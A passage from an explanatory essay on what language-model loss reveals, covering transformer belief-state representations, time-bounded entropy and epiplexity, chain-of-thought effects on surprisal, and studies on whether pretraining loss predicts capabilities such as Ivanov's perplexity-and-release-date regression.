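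These distinctions were spread across layers. The regression worked on the activations of all layers together but failed on each layer alone, including the last. That makes sense, because the last layer has to supply only the next forecast. A transformer can also predict this source perfectly without having a linear map from its activations to the beliefs, as another researcher showed by choosing a transformer's parameters by hand.

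### How attention changes the calculation

The update rule calculates each belief from the previous one, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, can only add up a weighted contribution from each token. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out what a single-layer transformer does instead.

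Attention starts from the belief of a reader with no context and adds a separate correction for each token, equal to the change in belief that the token would cause if the reader had seen nothing else. Older tokens get smaller corrections because the source may have changed state since. If Mess3 moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the correction from a token n places back is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. With x = 0.15, it shrinks by 45% with each step back.

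Adding separate corrections can give a different result from updating the belief. After "11" in the earlier example, the sum gives a probability of 2/3 for S₀ and 1/3 for S_R, although the two digits together prove that the state is S₀. Piotrowski and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in the networks trained on Mess3. Immediately after attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the correct one and closely matched the pattern predicted by the researchers' formula for added corrections. The next component of the transformer, which works on each position separately, stretched and compressed this pattern into nearly the correct one.

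The theory also predicted when one attention head would not be enough. If x is above 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's correction should switch sign with each step back. One head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. A transformer with one head predicted worse on such sources and recovered only part of the pattern. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones. These results come from single-layer networks and one family of sources, and the formula becomes less accurate when a single token reveals a lot about the hidden state.

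### Why low loss implies learning from context

Each belief determines the uncertainty about the next token. Averaging this uncertainty over all the beliefs a reader might hold after n tokens gives the conditional entropy H_n exactly. Riechers and colleagues calculated this curve for a range of artificial sources, including the Golden Mean and Even processes, and trained transformers on each. During training, the loss at each position converged to the calculated value. On the Golden Mean process, the loss reached the floor after one digit. On the Even process, the gap between the loss and the floor shrank exponentially, as the theory predicts.

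Real training data mixes many sources, and each document comes from only some of them. Riechers and colleagues tested a minimal version of this with a bag of coins that had different biases. They drew one coin for each training sequence and flipped it repeatedly, so the network had to infer the coin from the flips. With only a few coins, the network soon identifies the right one and the excess loss falls exponentially. As the number of coins grows, the excess approaches a power law of 1/(2n) nats after n flips, which is 0.005 nats after 100 flips and 0.0025 after 200. The trained networks followed this prediction too.

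The other coins in the bag affect the loss on any one coin. Suppose a network trained on very many coins is tested on a fair one. Before the first flip, it gives heads a probability of 1/2, and its expected loss is 0.693 nats. If the first flip is heads, it raises the probability of heads to 2/3, and its expected loss on the second flip rises to 0.752 nats. The loss comes back down only after more flips.

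The same reasoning explains why language models can learn from context, that is, pick up a pattern or task from the prompt without further training. The training loss is a sum over positions, and the lowest possible expected loss at each position is H_n. On mixed data, H_n falls along the sequence because the earlier tokens help identify the source. A network that did not use this evidence would have a loss above H_n at the later positions. Any network close to the minimum must therefore adjust its predictions to the earlier tokens, whatever its architecture.

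Riechers and colleagues also trained networks on sequences of filler words. Half the sequences mention a Mr. Dursley and the other half a Mr. Wonka. After training, a network that had seen one of the names in a sequence confidently predicted the same name after the next "Mr." It learned to do this abruptly, as did a recurrent network, which has no attention heads.

The argument applies to sequences from the mixture that the network trained on. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* leaves open what happens with prompts unlike anything in the training data. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) adds that, in general, analysing the ideal predictor does not predict how a network will generalise to new sequences. The coins are also a much easier case than text, where uncertainty falls far more slowly as context grows.

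### Predicting the network's own activations

All these tests require the correct beliefs, which nobody can calculate for ordinary text. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, devised a measure that doesn't need them. They insert an extra layer that compresses a network's activations at each token into a code, and train another component to predict each code from the earlier ones. Their measure, the hidden-state prediction loss, is the amount of information in a code that the earlier codes did not predict. Training keeps this amount as small as it can without harming next-token prediction, so the codes should mostly contain information that is both new and useful.

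They trained a transformer on four kinds of sequence: memorised strings, output from a small fixed set of automata, output from an automaton the network had never encountered, and random tokens. An automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a token. It generates a sequence by following arrows at random and emitting their labels. Next-token loss was highest on the random tokens. The new measure was high only on the unfamiliar automata, where the network had to infer the rules from the sequence.

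Among 1,000 unfamiliar automata, the measure was higher for the more complex ones, which take more bits to write down. Complex automata also tend to be less predictable, so the researchers controlled for next-token loss. The remaining link was modest, with a partial correlation of 0.37 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.43). The measure therefore accounts for about 14% of the variation in complexity that next-token loss leaves unexplained.

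This does not measure C_μ. The measure was low for the familiar automata, even though they too have hidden states that a good predictor has to track. It seems to depend more on how much the network must learn about the source while reading. It also rises when a random string appears twice, because the network has to remember the first copy to predict the second. Herrmann and colleagues consider this a flaw, since copying isn't complex in the usual sense, although excess entropy would also count the remembered information.

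They also added the layer to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In the later part of the network, the measure was higher for unfamiliar novels and computer code than for multiplication tables, software licences and shuffled words. But its partial correlation with the difficulty of mathematics problems was only 0.079, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

### Too many states to store

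In 2024, Shai and colleagues ran experiments on sources with three to five hidden states. They expected a complete belief for natural language to need more numbers than a network has activations, so a model would have to compress it. It could do this by keeping separate beliefs about separate things, such as the topic of a text and the grammar of the current sentence.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this with five small sources running side by side. Each combination of their outputs was a single token, so the individual tokens did not show that there were five sources. A joint belief about all five takes 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take two each, or 10 in total. During training, the number of dimensions needed to describe 95% of the variation in the activations fell to about 10. Larger networks with ample room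 for the joint belief gave similar results. When the sources were not quite independent, separate beliefs lost some information, but the networks still learned them first and added dimensions later.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this to sources that react to each other's output. A linear map recovered the belief about each source almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. They also overwrote the network's belief about one source with a belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and those that the new belief implies, so the network does use these beliefs to predict. Overwriting did not work well for some other sources.

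### From artificial sources to real text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks trained on small artificial sources. Several studies in 2026 came closer to natural language, but none combined a large language model, ordinary text and hidden states that the researchers knew in advance.

Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had invented for the study. They didn't train the language models further. Once the language models' predictions had settled, a linear map recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. Overwriting a belief changed the predictions accordingly. The high R² values are partly misleading, because for most types of source, the researchers also got fairly high values from sequences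 in which each letter depended at most on the previous one. They had also selected sources with low entropy that the models predicted well. The study shows that large models can track hidden states in a long artificial sequence, but not whether they do so when reading prose.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for beliefs in Google's Gemma-2-9B as it read web pages. Beliefs about three states should fill a triangle, so Levinson looked for groups of features whose joint activity fills a triangle, or the equivalent shape for more states. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three random groups passed this test. One of the five successful groups seemed to represent grammatical person, and pushing the activations towards a corner of its triangle often changed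 the text in the expected way. But its score of 0.42 was not far above the 0.36 of the best random group. Levinson calls the findings preliminary because no one can calculate what the correct beliefs would be.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was, from 0 to 10, after each sentence. A linear map from the model's activations predicted the ratings, and changing the activations changed the ratings. But the ratings came from the model itself, and there is no ideal predictor to compare them with.

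The correct beliefs about hidden states are unknown for ordinary text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden state. A small Gemma model wrote 400,000 passages of 256 tokens while one of eight unrelated features influenced its choice of words. The features were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active feature changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea knew the rule for these changes and the model's probabilities, so he could calculate the correct belief about the active feature at every token.

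A transformer trained from scratch on these passages tracked the hidden state imperfectly. A linear map recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active feature 58% of the time. An ideal observer would be right 76% of the time, and random guessing 12.5%. Most of this performance came from recognising the features in recent words. A second network, trained on passages where the feature could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52% on the same test. Only the difference between the two networks' scores can come from learning the order of the ring. As expected, that difference disappeared in the part of each passage before the feature first changed.

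## Does the floor depend on how much the predictor can compute?

The ideal predictors in the earlier sections had unlimited time to calculate, but real predictors don't. A pseudorandom generator shows how much this can matter. It is a short program that stretches a key, such as 128 random bits, into a much longer string of digits that look random. The machine learning library JAX does this by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the key.

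Suppose the output is a million binary digits long. The key determines all of them, so the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 128 bits, or about 0.0001 bits per digit. An ideal predictor could try every possible key, and soon after the 128th digit, only the right one would usually still fit. But there are 2¹²⁸ keys, far too many for any computer to try. If the generator is secure, no efficient program without the key can predict the next digit noticeably better than chance, so its loss stays close to 1 bit per digit. The floor for this source is therefore 0.0001 or 1 bit per digit, depending on how much the predictor can compute. (Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on them.)

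### Structure and noise under a time limit

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a floor for predictors with limited time. They consider every program that can assign a probability to any possible dataset, and generate samples, within a time limit T. Such a program, P, allows a description of the dataset X in two parts: the program itself, then the data compressed with the program's probabilities. The best program has the lowest value of

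length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure a predictor with this time limit can use. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data still looks random to such a predictor.

Here is a made-up example with three programs, in which all lengths and totals are in millions of bits.

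| Program | Length | Surprisal per token | Total for 1 million tokens | Total for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 0.001 | 4 bits | 4.001 | 40.001 |
| Common phrases | 0.5 | 3 bits | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| Grammar and facts | 2 | 2.5 bits | 4.5 | 27 |

For a million tokens, the program with common phrases gives the shortest total, so the epiplexity is 0.5 million bits and the time-bounded entropy is 3 bits per token. For ten million tokens, the program with grammar and facts saves more bits on the text than its extra length adds, so the epiplexity rises to 2 million bits and the time-bounded entropy falls to 2.5 bits per token. If that program were too slow for the time limit, the floor would stay at 3 bits per token.

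Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best predictor is a tiny program that gives each side a probability of 1/2. An endlessly repeated phrase has very little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator is like coin flips for any efficient predictor, because its time-bounded entropy is almost the maximum and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. The theorem concerns the average over all keys. A program with one key built in would predict that key's output perfectly but be useless for the others. Measures that ignore computing time, including statistical complexity, cannot classify this output as random.

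Web pages and code contain some such strings, including encrypted data. The entropy of text may therefore be lower than any loss a practical model could reach, and nobody knows by how much.

Proving that a dataset has a lot of structure is much harder. Finzi and colleagues prove only that, for some sources, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the dataset's size. Ignoring constants, that lower bound is about 40 bits for a trillion bits of data. The much larger figures for real data are estimates from trained networks.

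### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so researchers consider only neural networks. Finzi and colleagues measure a network's length as a program by the information that goes into it during training. The size of its parameters would be a poor measure, because a network with a billion parameters may have learned very little.

Their simpler method uses the training curve. A sender starts with an untrained network, compresses each batch of data with the network's current predictions, and then trains the network on that batch. A receiver who repeats these steps recovers the data and ends up with the same trained network. The message length is the total loss during training, which pays for both the data and the network. Subtracting what the data would cost with the finished network leaves an estimate for the network alone:

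epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss on each token when first seen − final network's loss on that token)

This is the area between the training curve and its final loss. The area is small for noise, because the loss never falls, and for trivial patterns, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large only when the loss falls a lot over a long stretch of training.

Excess entropy is also an area between a falling curve and its floor, but that curve plots loss against context length for a predictor that already knows the source, while the training curve is for a network that is still learning it. A loaded die with 10,000 faces has an excess entropy of zero, because past rolls don't help a predictor that knows the probabilities. A network needs a lot of data to learn those probabilities, so its training area is large. A source that prints 1,000 random digits, repeats them, and starts again with new ones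 has a large excess entropy but a small training area, because the rule to learn is short.

The training-curve estimate is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not bound the difference, and it does not guarantee a program that runs within the time limit. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method. A student network generates many random passages, and a teacher network trained on real data determines which of them the student trains on. The receiver has the same student and the same random seed, so the sender only needs to transmit the index of the chosen passage. That takes few bits when the student's and teacher's predictions are already similar. In practice, researchers don't send these messages. They add up the divergence between teacher and student over training, which nearly equals the messages' total length.

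Finzi and colleagues found that the training-curve estimate is usually several times larger than the stricter one, but the two correlate well, particularly among similar datasets. The stricter method typically takes 2 to 10 times as long to run.

### Simple rules, difficult predictions

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on cellular automata, which are rows of 0s and 1s that change step by step. A rule sets each cell's new value based only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. They trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With Rule 15, the networks soon predicted the result perfectly, so there was little structure and little noise. With Rule 30, they made no progress, and almost all the information looked random. With Rule 54, the loss kept falling as training continued, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short, so the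 length of a rule does not determine how much a network can learn from its output.

In another experiment, the networks had to predict the result of four steps of Rule 30 without seeing the first h of the 32 starting cells. The hidden cells can be filled in 2^h ways, and the loss for the whole row settled at h bits, the lowest possible value. But the compute needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. This would happen if the network tried every possible start and discarded those that didn't fit the cells it had already seen. The estimated epiplexity also rose with h, although hiding a few cells adds almost nothing to the program that generates the data.

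Predicting a text can likewise take more computation than writing it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a murder mystery that reveals the murderer's name near the end. The author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards. To predict the name, a model has to work backwards from the clues.

Finzi and colleagues tested an easier version of this with random sequences drawn from eight symbols. Each sequence followed its own table of probabilities for which symbol comes next, and the network saw only part of the table. It used the visible part directly and estimated the rest from the sequence. The network's loss reached the theoretical minimum, which requires both methods, although the program that generated the sequences only looked up probabilities in the table. Estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all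 or none of it was.

### The order of the data

Under Shannon's definition, the total entropy of two pieces of data is the same whichever comes first. For a predictor with limited time, the order can matter. If a text gives two large prime numbers and then their product, the product is easy to predict. If the product comes first, it determines the primes, but no known method finds them quickly on an ordinary computer. Finzi and colleagues saw a similar difference with eight steps of Rule 30. Their networks' loss reached the entropy when they predicted the final state from the initial state, but not when they predicted the initial state from the final one.

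They also trained models with 1 million to 160 million parameters on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position of the pieces, and the other gave the position first. The final position is easy to calculate from the moves, but the moves are much harder to work out from the position. With enough compute, the position-first data had a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. With little compute, the difference disappeared, probably because the models learned only surface patterns common to both formats.

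The researchers then trained a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples of each. The two models did equally well at finding the best moves in chess puzzles, but the position-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the harder order forced this model to develop a better understanding of positions.

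That is plausible, but the format of the tasks could also explain the result. The judging task gave a position and asked for a rating, which was closer to the position-first data. The puzzles gave a sequence of moves, which should have favoured the other model, but the two models scored equally. This is some evidence for the researchers' explanation. A judging task that described each game by its moves would be a better test, because it would remove the position-first model's advantage in format.

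### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues trained models on web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using at most 5 billion tokens of each. With the stricter method, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Even in text, structure was a tiny fraction of the information. The researchers suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on it gives models such broadly useful abilities. Qiu and colleagues also found more structure in text than in images.

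These comparisons depend on what counts as a token. In Finzi and colleagues' experiment, a token was one character of text or one pixel of an image, and there is no natural way to equate the two. The networks were transformers that read each image as a single line of pixels. If another kind of network could find patterns in images that these missed, some of the 99% would turn out to be structure.

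### From a scaling law to epiplexity

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues use published scaling laws in place of training curves. Suppose that the loss of a very large model after D training tokens is E + (D₀/D)^α_D, where D₀ is a constant. The area above the final loss is then

epiplexity ≈ α_D/(1 − α_D) × D × (D₀/D)^α_D

The last factor is the reducible loss per token at the end of training. For a trillion tokens of text, the original Chinchilla constants give a reducible loss of 0.156 nats per token and an α_D of 0.285. The epiplexity is 0.40 × 10¹² × 0.156, or about 62 billion nats (11 gigabytes). The time-bounded entropy is about 1.85 trillion nats, 30 times as much.

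The same formula gives these results for other data, with the constants Finzi and colleagues use. "Coded" means that another network first turned patches of the image or video into symbols from a fixed list.

| A trillion tokens of | α_D | E (nats per token) | Epiplexity (billion nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 1.69 | 62 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.399 | 2.30 | 3.5 |
| Images, 32 × 32, coded | 0.560 | 3.32 | 9.6 |
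| Video, coded | 0.718 | 1.15 | 5.2 |

The floor does not determine how much structure the data contains. Video has the lowest E, but text has 12 times as much epiplexity as video. Coding the images nearly triples their epiplexity per token, perhaps because models can then focus on objects and shapes instead of single pixels.

The formula assumes that the model is so large that only the amount of data limits it, that it trains on as many tokens as it has to describe, and that the power law holds throughout training. The power law can't be right at the very beginning, where it gives an absurdly high loss, but the first billion tokens contribute only about 2% of the area for text. A more serious problem is that a scaling law relates the final losses of separate training runs, not the losses along a single run. The estimate also depends on the fitted constants. With Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla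 data, it falls from 62 to 49 billion nats for text. E cancels out of the formula, but uncertainty about E still affects the estimate through α_D, because the same losses often fit equally well with a higher E and a larger α_D.

### Thinking before each token

A standard language model does a limited amount of calculation before each token, but it can do more by first writing out a chain of thought. The chain of thought adds no information about the text, because the model produces it from what it has already read. A predictor with unlimited time would therefore gain nothing from it. If thinking lowers a real model's average surprisal, part of the model's loss came from too little calculation.

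Suppose a text contains the product of two four-digit numbers, and a model that answers immediately has to guess four of the digits at random. Those digits have a total surprisal of 13.3 bits. If the model worked out the product first, their surprisal would be almost zero. Most tokens need no such calculation, so the effect on average loss could be small.

Two training methods from 2025 apply this idea to ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, a model reasons before guessing each next token and is rewarded if the guess is right, regardless of the probability it gave that token. In *RLP*, the reward is how much lower the real next token's surprisal is when the model reasons first than when a slowly updated copy of the model predicts it without reasoning. But the reward would also rise if the copy's direct predictions got worse, which could happen because the training does not include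 the usual next-token loss.

A clearer test would give the same total compute to a model that uses chain-of-thought reasoning and to the best model that doesn't, then compare their average surprisal on new text. OpenAI has observed that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity, but its published losses are for base models, so the observation doesn't settle the question.

Finzi and colleagues made such a comparison with Rule 54. Some networks predicted the result of 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out every fourth intermediate row. At small compute budgets, writing out the steps made the total description longer. Above a certain budget, the description suddenly became much shorter and the estimated epiplexity dropped. The researchers think the networks that wrote out steps had learned the short rule and could apply it repeatedly, whereas the direct predictors needed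 many approximate rules about how patterns move and collide.

In this case, more computing power left less structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues expect the opposite for natural data at realistic budgets, with epiplexity rising and time-bounded entropy falling as compute grows.

### Does more structure mean better transfer?

Finzi and colleagues hope that epiplexity will help developers choose training data, because a model that has learned more structure has more to reuse on new tasks. They stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, since the structure may be irrelevant to it.

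In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call the link between epiplexity and transfer "largely untested". The team includes two of the researchers who introduced epiplexity. They trained a separate model on each of five collections, including Wikipedia, GitHub code and medical papers. Epiplexity correlated strongly with average accuracy on seven other tasks (r = 0.88), but with only five models the result is borderline (p = 0.05). They also used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose training data for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which averaged 43.3% accuracy on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method and 42.2% with no selection.

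*PRECOCIAL* (2026) has a larger sample of 26 programs that generate artificial training data. It judges each program by how well a network trained on its output later learned to predict Wikipedia text. Programs with higher epiplexity generally led to lower perplexity on that text, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The final loss on the artificial data had almost no correlation with perplexity (−0.08). But epiplexity was better at separating broad types of program than at picking the best of several similar ones. In two of three automated searches for better programs, the final version gave better results than an earlier version with higher epiplexity.

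Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built two artificial datasets to show how such a ranking can fail. One had rich patterns irrelevant to a later task, and the other had simpler patterns but more that were relevant. In two of three runs, the dataset with the higher structure score led to worse performance on the task. However, Li's score is essentially the negative of the lowest held-out loss, so it falls as that loss rises. That makes it a poor stand-in for epiplexity, which was higher for the chess data despite the higher loss. The experiment therefore supports the general warning about irrelevant structure more than it tests epiplexity.

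### Whose structure is it?

Any estimate of epiplexity depends on the network being trained. If a better network reached each loss with half as much data, its training area at the same final loss would be half as large. Using their stricter method, Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, even with up to a hundred times as many parameters. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that considering only one type of network and training method introduces errors, but they expect large differences between datasets to remain.

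The way the training-curve method divides the information is also a problem. The method assumes that the description contains a trained network followed by the compressed data. A very short program could instead start with an untrained network and train it while reading the data. If both networks train on as much data as they have to describe, the two descriptions have practically the same total length. But the second program contains almost no structure, because everything its network learns counts toward the length of the compressed data. Since the formal definition chooses the shorter program in a tie, the epiplexity would be close to zero.

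The stricter method partly resolves this, because it describes a trained network in far fewer bits than the training area implies, so sending the trained network gives a shorter total. But a program that starts with a partly trained network and keeps learning might be shorter still, and it would put less of the information into the structure part.

Older measures of structure, which set no time limit, have similar difficulties. Bloem et al. conclude in *Two Problems for Sophistication* that measuring structure objectively may be impossible. Epiplexity estimates are therefore more reliable for comparing datasets with the same network and method than for calculating how much a better model could still learn from text.

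## Do loss and complexity predict which capabilities are still to come?

Suppose a model learns a skill that matters for one token in 10,000, or about once every 25 pages, and the skill raises the probability of the right token from 0.6% to 89%. This lowers the loss on that token by 5 nats, but the average loss by only 0.0005 nats. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.11 nats between February and November 2026, enough to account for 220 such skills.

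Differences this small are hard to measure. If two models' surprisals on the same token typically differ by half a nat in either direction, the average difference over n tokens has an error of about 0.5/√n. It takes 4 million tokens for a true difference of 0.0005 nats to be twice that error. Even then, the average can't show whether the better model has learned a new skill or become slightly better at spelling.

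Small improvements can matter a lot in long tasks. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* gives the example of a 1,000-step process in which the reliability of each step rises from 99.9% to 99.99%. If a single wrong step ruins the result, the success rate rises from 37% to 90%. If each step is one token, the loss on those tokens falls by only 0.0009 nats.

### Are the last bits the deepest?

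In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that the last reductions in loss require the most intelligence. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5 bits, learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together lowers it to below 3. After that, each improvement is smaller and harder. Branwen imagines a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random needs one more bit than a model that predicts "she" from the name. Averaged over the sentence, the difference is less than 0.02 bits per character. Forgetting that someone in a story has died raises the average loss even less, but any reader would notice the mistake.

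Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, at least 0.4 bits better than the models of the time. The gap, in Branwen's view, was everything the models still got wrong, including cause and effect, common sense and people's motives. Branwen compared this to human lives, in which most everyday actions go well for everyone, but one bad decision among millions can put a person in prison.

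The argument requires a model that predicts every passage as well as a person could. A low average loss doesn't guarantee this, because a model can make up for poor reasoning with an excellent memory for names, phrases and page layouts. The small public models that Scheibner and colleagues tested had a loss of only about half a bit per character on web pages after nearly 10,000 characters of context. These models don't understand everything a person does, yet their loss is lower than Branwen's human figure, though that figure is for different text and less context.

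The things a model learns late may also be rare without being deep. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes scaling laws to the increasingly rare features found throughout natural data. Learning the name of a village's river and learning the key step in an unusual proof could each reduce the loss by 5 nats on one token in 10,000, and both would lower the average loss by the same amount. Branwen had considered a version of this objection, in which a model keeps absorbing facts but never learns to reason. Part of the remaining loss is also noise that no model can remove.

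GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. The essay says loss fell by about half from GPT-2 to GPT-3, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. In nats, loss fell from 2.3 to 1.73, about a quarter, and the two figures probably come from different test texts. The correction helps Branwen's case because it means the same gain in ability came with a smaller fall in loss.

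The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, agreed that perfect prediction would require a large share of human abilities, but doubted that feasible increases in scale would produce them. Most of the important abilities might appear only as loss falls the last small amount toward the entropy of text, a difference too small to distinguish from sampling error. nost also questioned the evidence from GPT-3, because a prompt tests both whether a model can do a task and whether it can infer which task is intended. BERT-Large, which is 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the same tasks after training on examples of them.

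nost expected larger models to make existing skills more reliable and to make little progress in abstract reasoning. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 contradict that forecast. They are weaker evidence for Branwen's argument, because the models had further training after pretraining and lower loss may not deserve all the credit.

### Where loss tracks ability

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 sets of test questions, models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

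On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Other researchers had suggested that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress towards a right answer. Du and colleagues therefore rescored the exam questions by the probability the models gave to the correct option, but the threshold remained.

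Du and colleagues found these thresholds by testing models on both sides of them. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies to one mixture of text, one tokenizer and one type of network. The method can't identify which tasks have thresholds at losses that no model has reached, and they say there may be no new thresholds at larger scales.

If someone did know a threshold in advance, a scaling law would give the model size needed to reach it. With unlimited data, the Chinchilla formula becomes

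N = (A / (threshold − E))^(1/α_N)

so the answer depends on how far the threshold lies above the irreducible loss, E. For an invented threshold of 1.90 nats, the original Chinchilla constants give 4.7 billion parameters, and Epoch AI's refit gives 67 billion. For a threshold of 1.80, the original constants give 31 billion, while the refit implies that no model will ever get there. Both sets of constants fit the measured losses closely, so a small disagreement about the floor can become a large disagreement about when an ability will appear.

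Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models from many developers. They measured loss, in bits per character, on recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, and scored the models on 12 benchmarks. Within each area, scores rose almost in a straight line as loss fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. The correlation was much weaker between mathematics scores and loss on web pages, or between general knowledge scores and loss on code. By the same logic, OpenAI's losses on its own code should be most informative about programming ability.

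Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of the straight-line fit for mathematics because these seemed to have seen benchmark questions in training. The Qwen models scored better than expected from their loss, and seeing benchmark questions is one way that scores can improve without a matching gain in prediction. The researchers also studied only models that already had the abilities in question. They warn that the relationship between loss and scores may not hold for models that lack those abilities, which are the models that matter for forecasting new capabilities.

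*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds similar regularities across models of several sizes and several ways of getting more out of limited training data. Average accuracy on five benchmarks, including reading comprehension, follows a single curve when plotted against loss on new text. Small models almost never succeed on harder tasks, such as word problems and programming, so for these the paper measures the surprisal of the correct answer, which also follows a single curve. But the surprisal of an answer is itself a prediction loss, so it is less surprising that it falls with loss on new text, and a steady fall doesn't show when a model will start to get the answer right.

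### Same loss, different ability

Loss predicts capabilities less reliably when models differ in how they were built or what happened after pretraining. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared two networks trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and the other with 256 narrower ones. The wide network had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on the test tasks.

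*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's parameters small, during pretraining, then trained each model further on reasoning problems. Models with a lower pretraining loss usually did better afterwards. But in three of the five groups of models, some models with a lower loss did worse than models with a higher one, and the setting that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best final model.

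The differences are larger among commercial models. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on figures that Kaplan published, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 both scored well above GPT-4o at about the same loss, with o1 at 142.5 and GPT-4o at 127. Reinforcement learning after pretraining is the most likely reason for most of these gaps.

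Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight reasoning models (those with public parameters) also estimated the size of this effect. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov corrected their base models' losses for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

capability = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the index. The value of c was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so a reasoning model should score about 7 points higher than one released a year earlier whose base model predicts text equally well. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so c was 52% of their rate of improvement (95% interval 35% to 75%).

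If the result applied to every developer, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it applies so widely, partly because a cap would push developers to find other ways to improve their models. Restricting the data to one lab's models changed the estimate more than other checks did, but 52% was still within the margin of error.

The release date is also a proxy for everything else that changed over those 18 months. Later models may have had better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, or more training material that resembled the benchmarks. The 52% therefore includes all progress that base-model loss does not reflect, and some of it may be higher test scores without greater ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) also points out that the spacing of the index depends on modelling assumptions, so 7 points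 need not mean the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale.

Still, a simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

Mowshowitz concludes that perplexity leaves out "at least half the picture" because it measures only pretraining, but still considers it highly useful. He cares most about how loss changes within one developer's family of models, where the numbers are easier to compare. Yudkowsky remarked that even within OpenAI's family, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Branwen had made the same point in an imaginary dialogue in 2020. Asked what larger versions of GPT-3 would learn, Branwen answered "I don't know" and knew of nobody who did.

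This is a serious gap in the case for using loss to forecast capabilities. Pachocki expects new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but that doesn't fill the gap, because he names no ability whose absence would prove him wrong.

### How much is left to learn?

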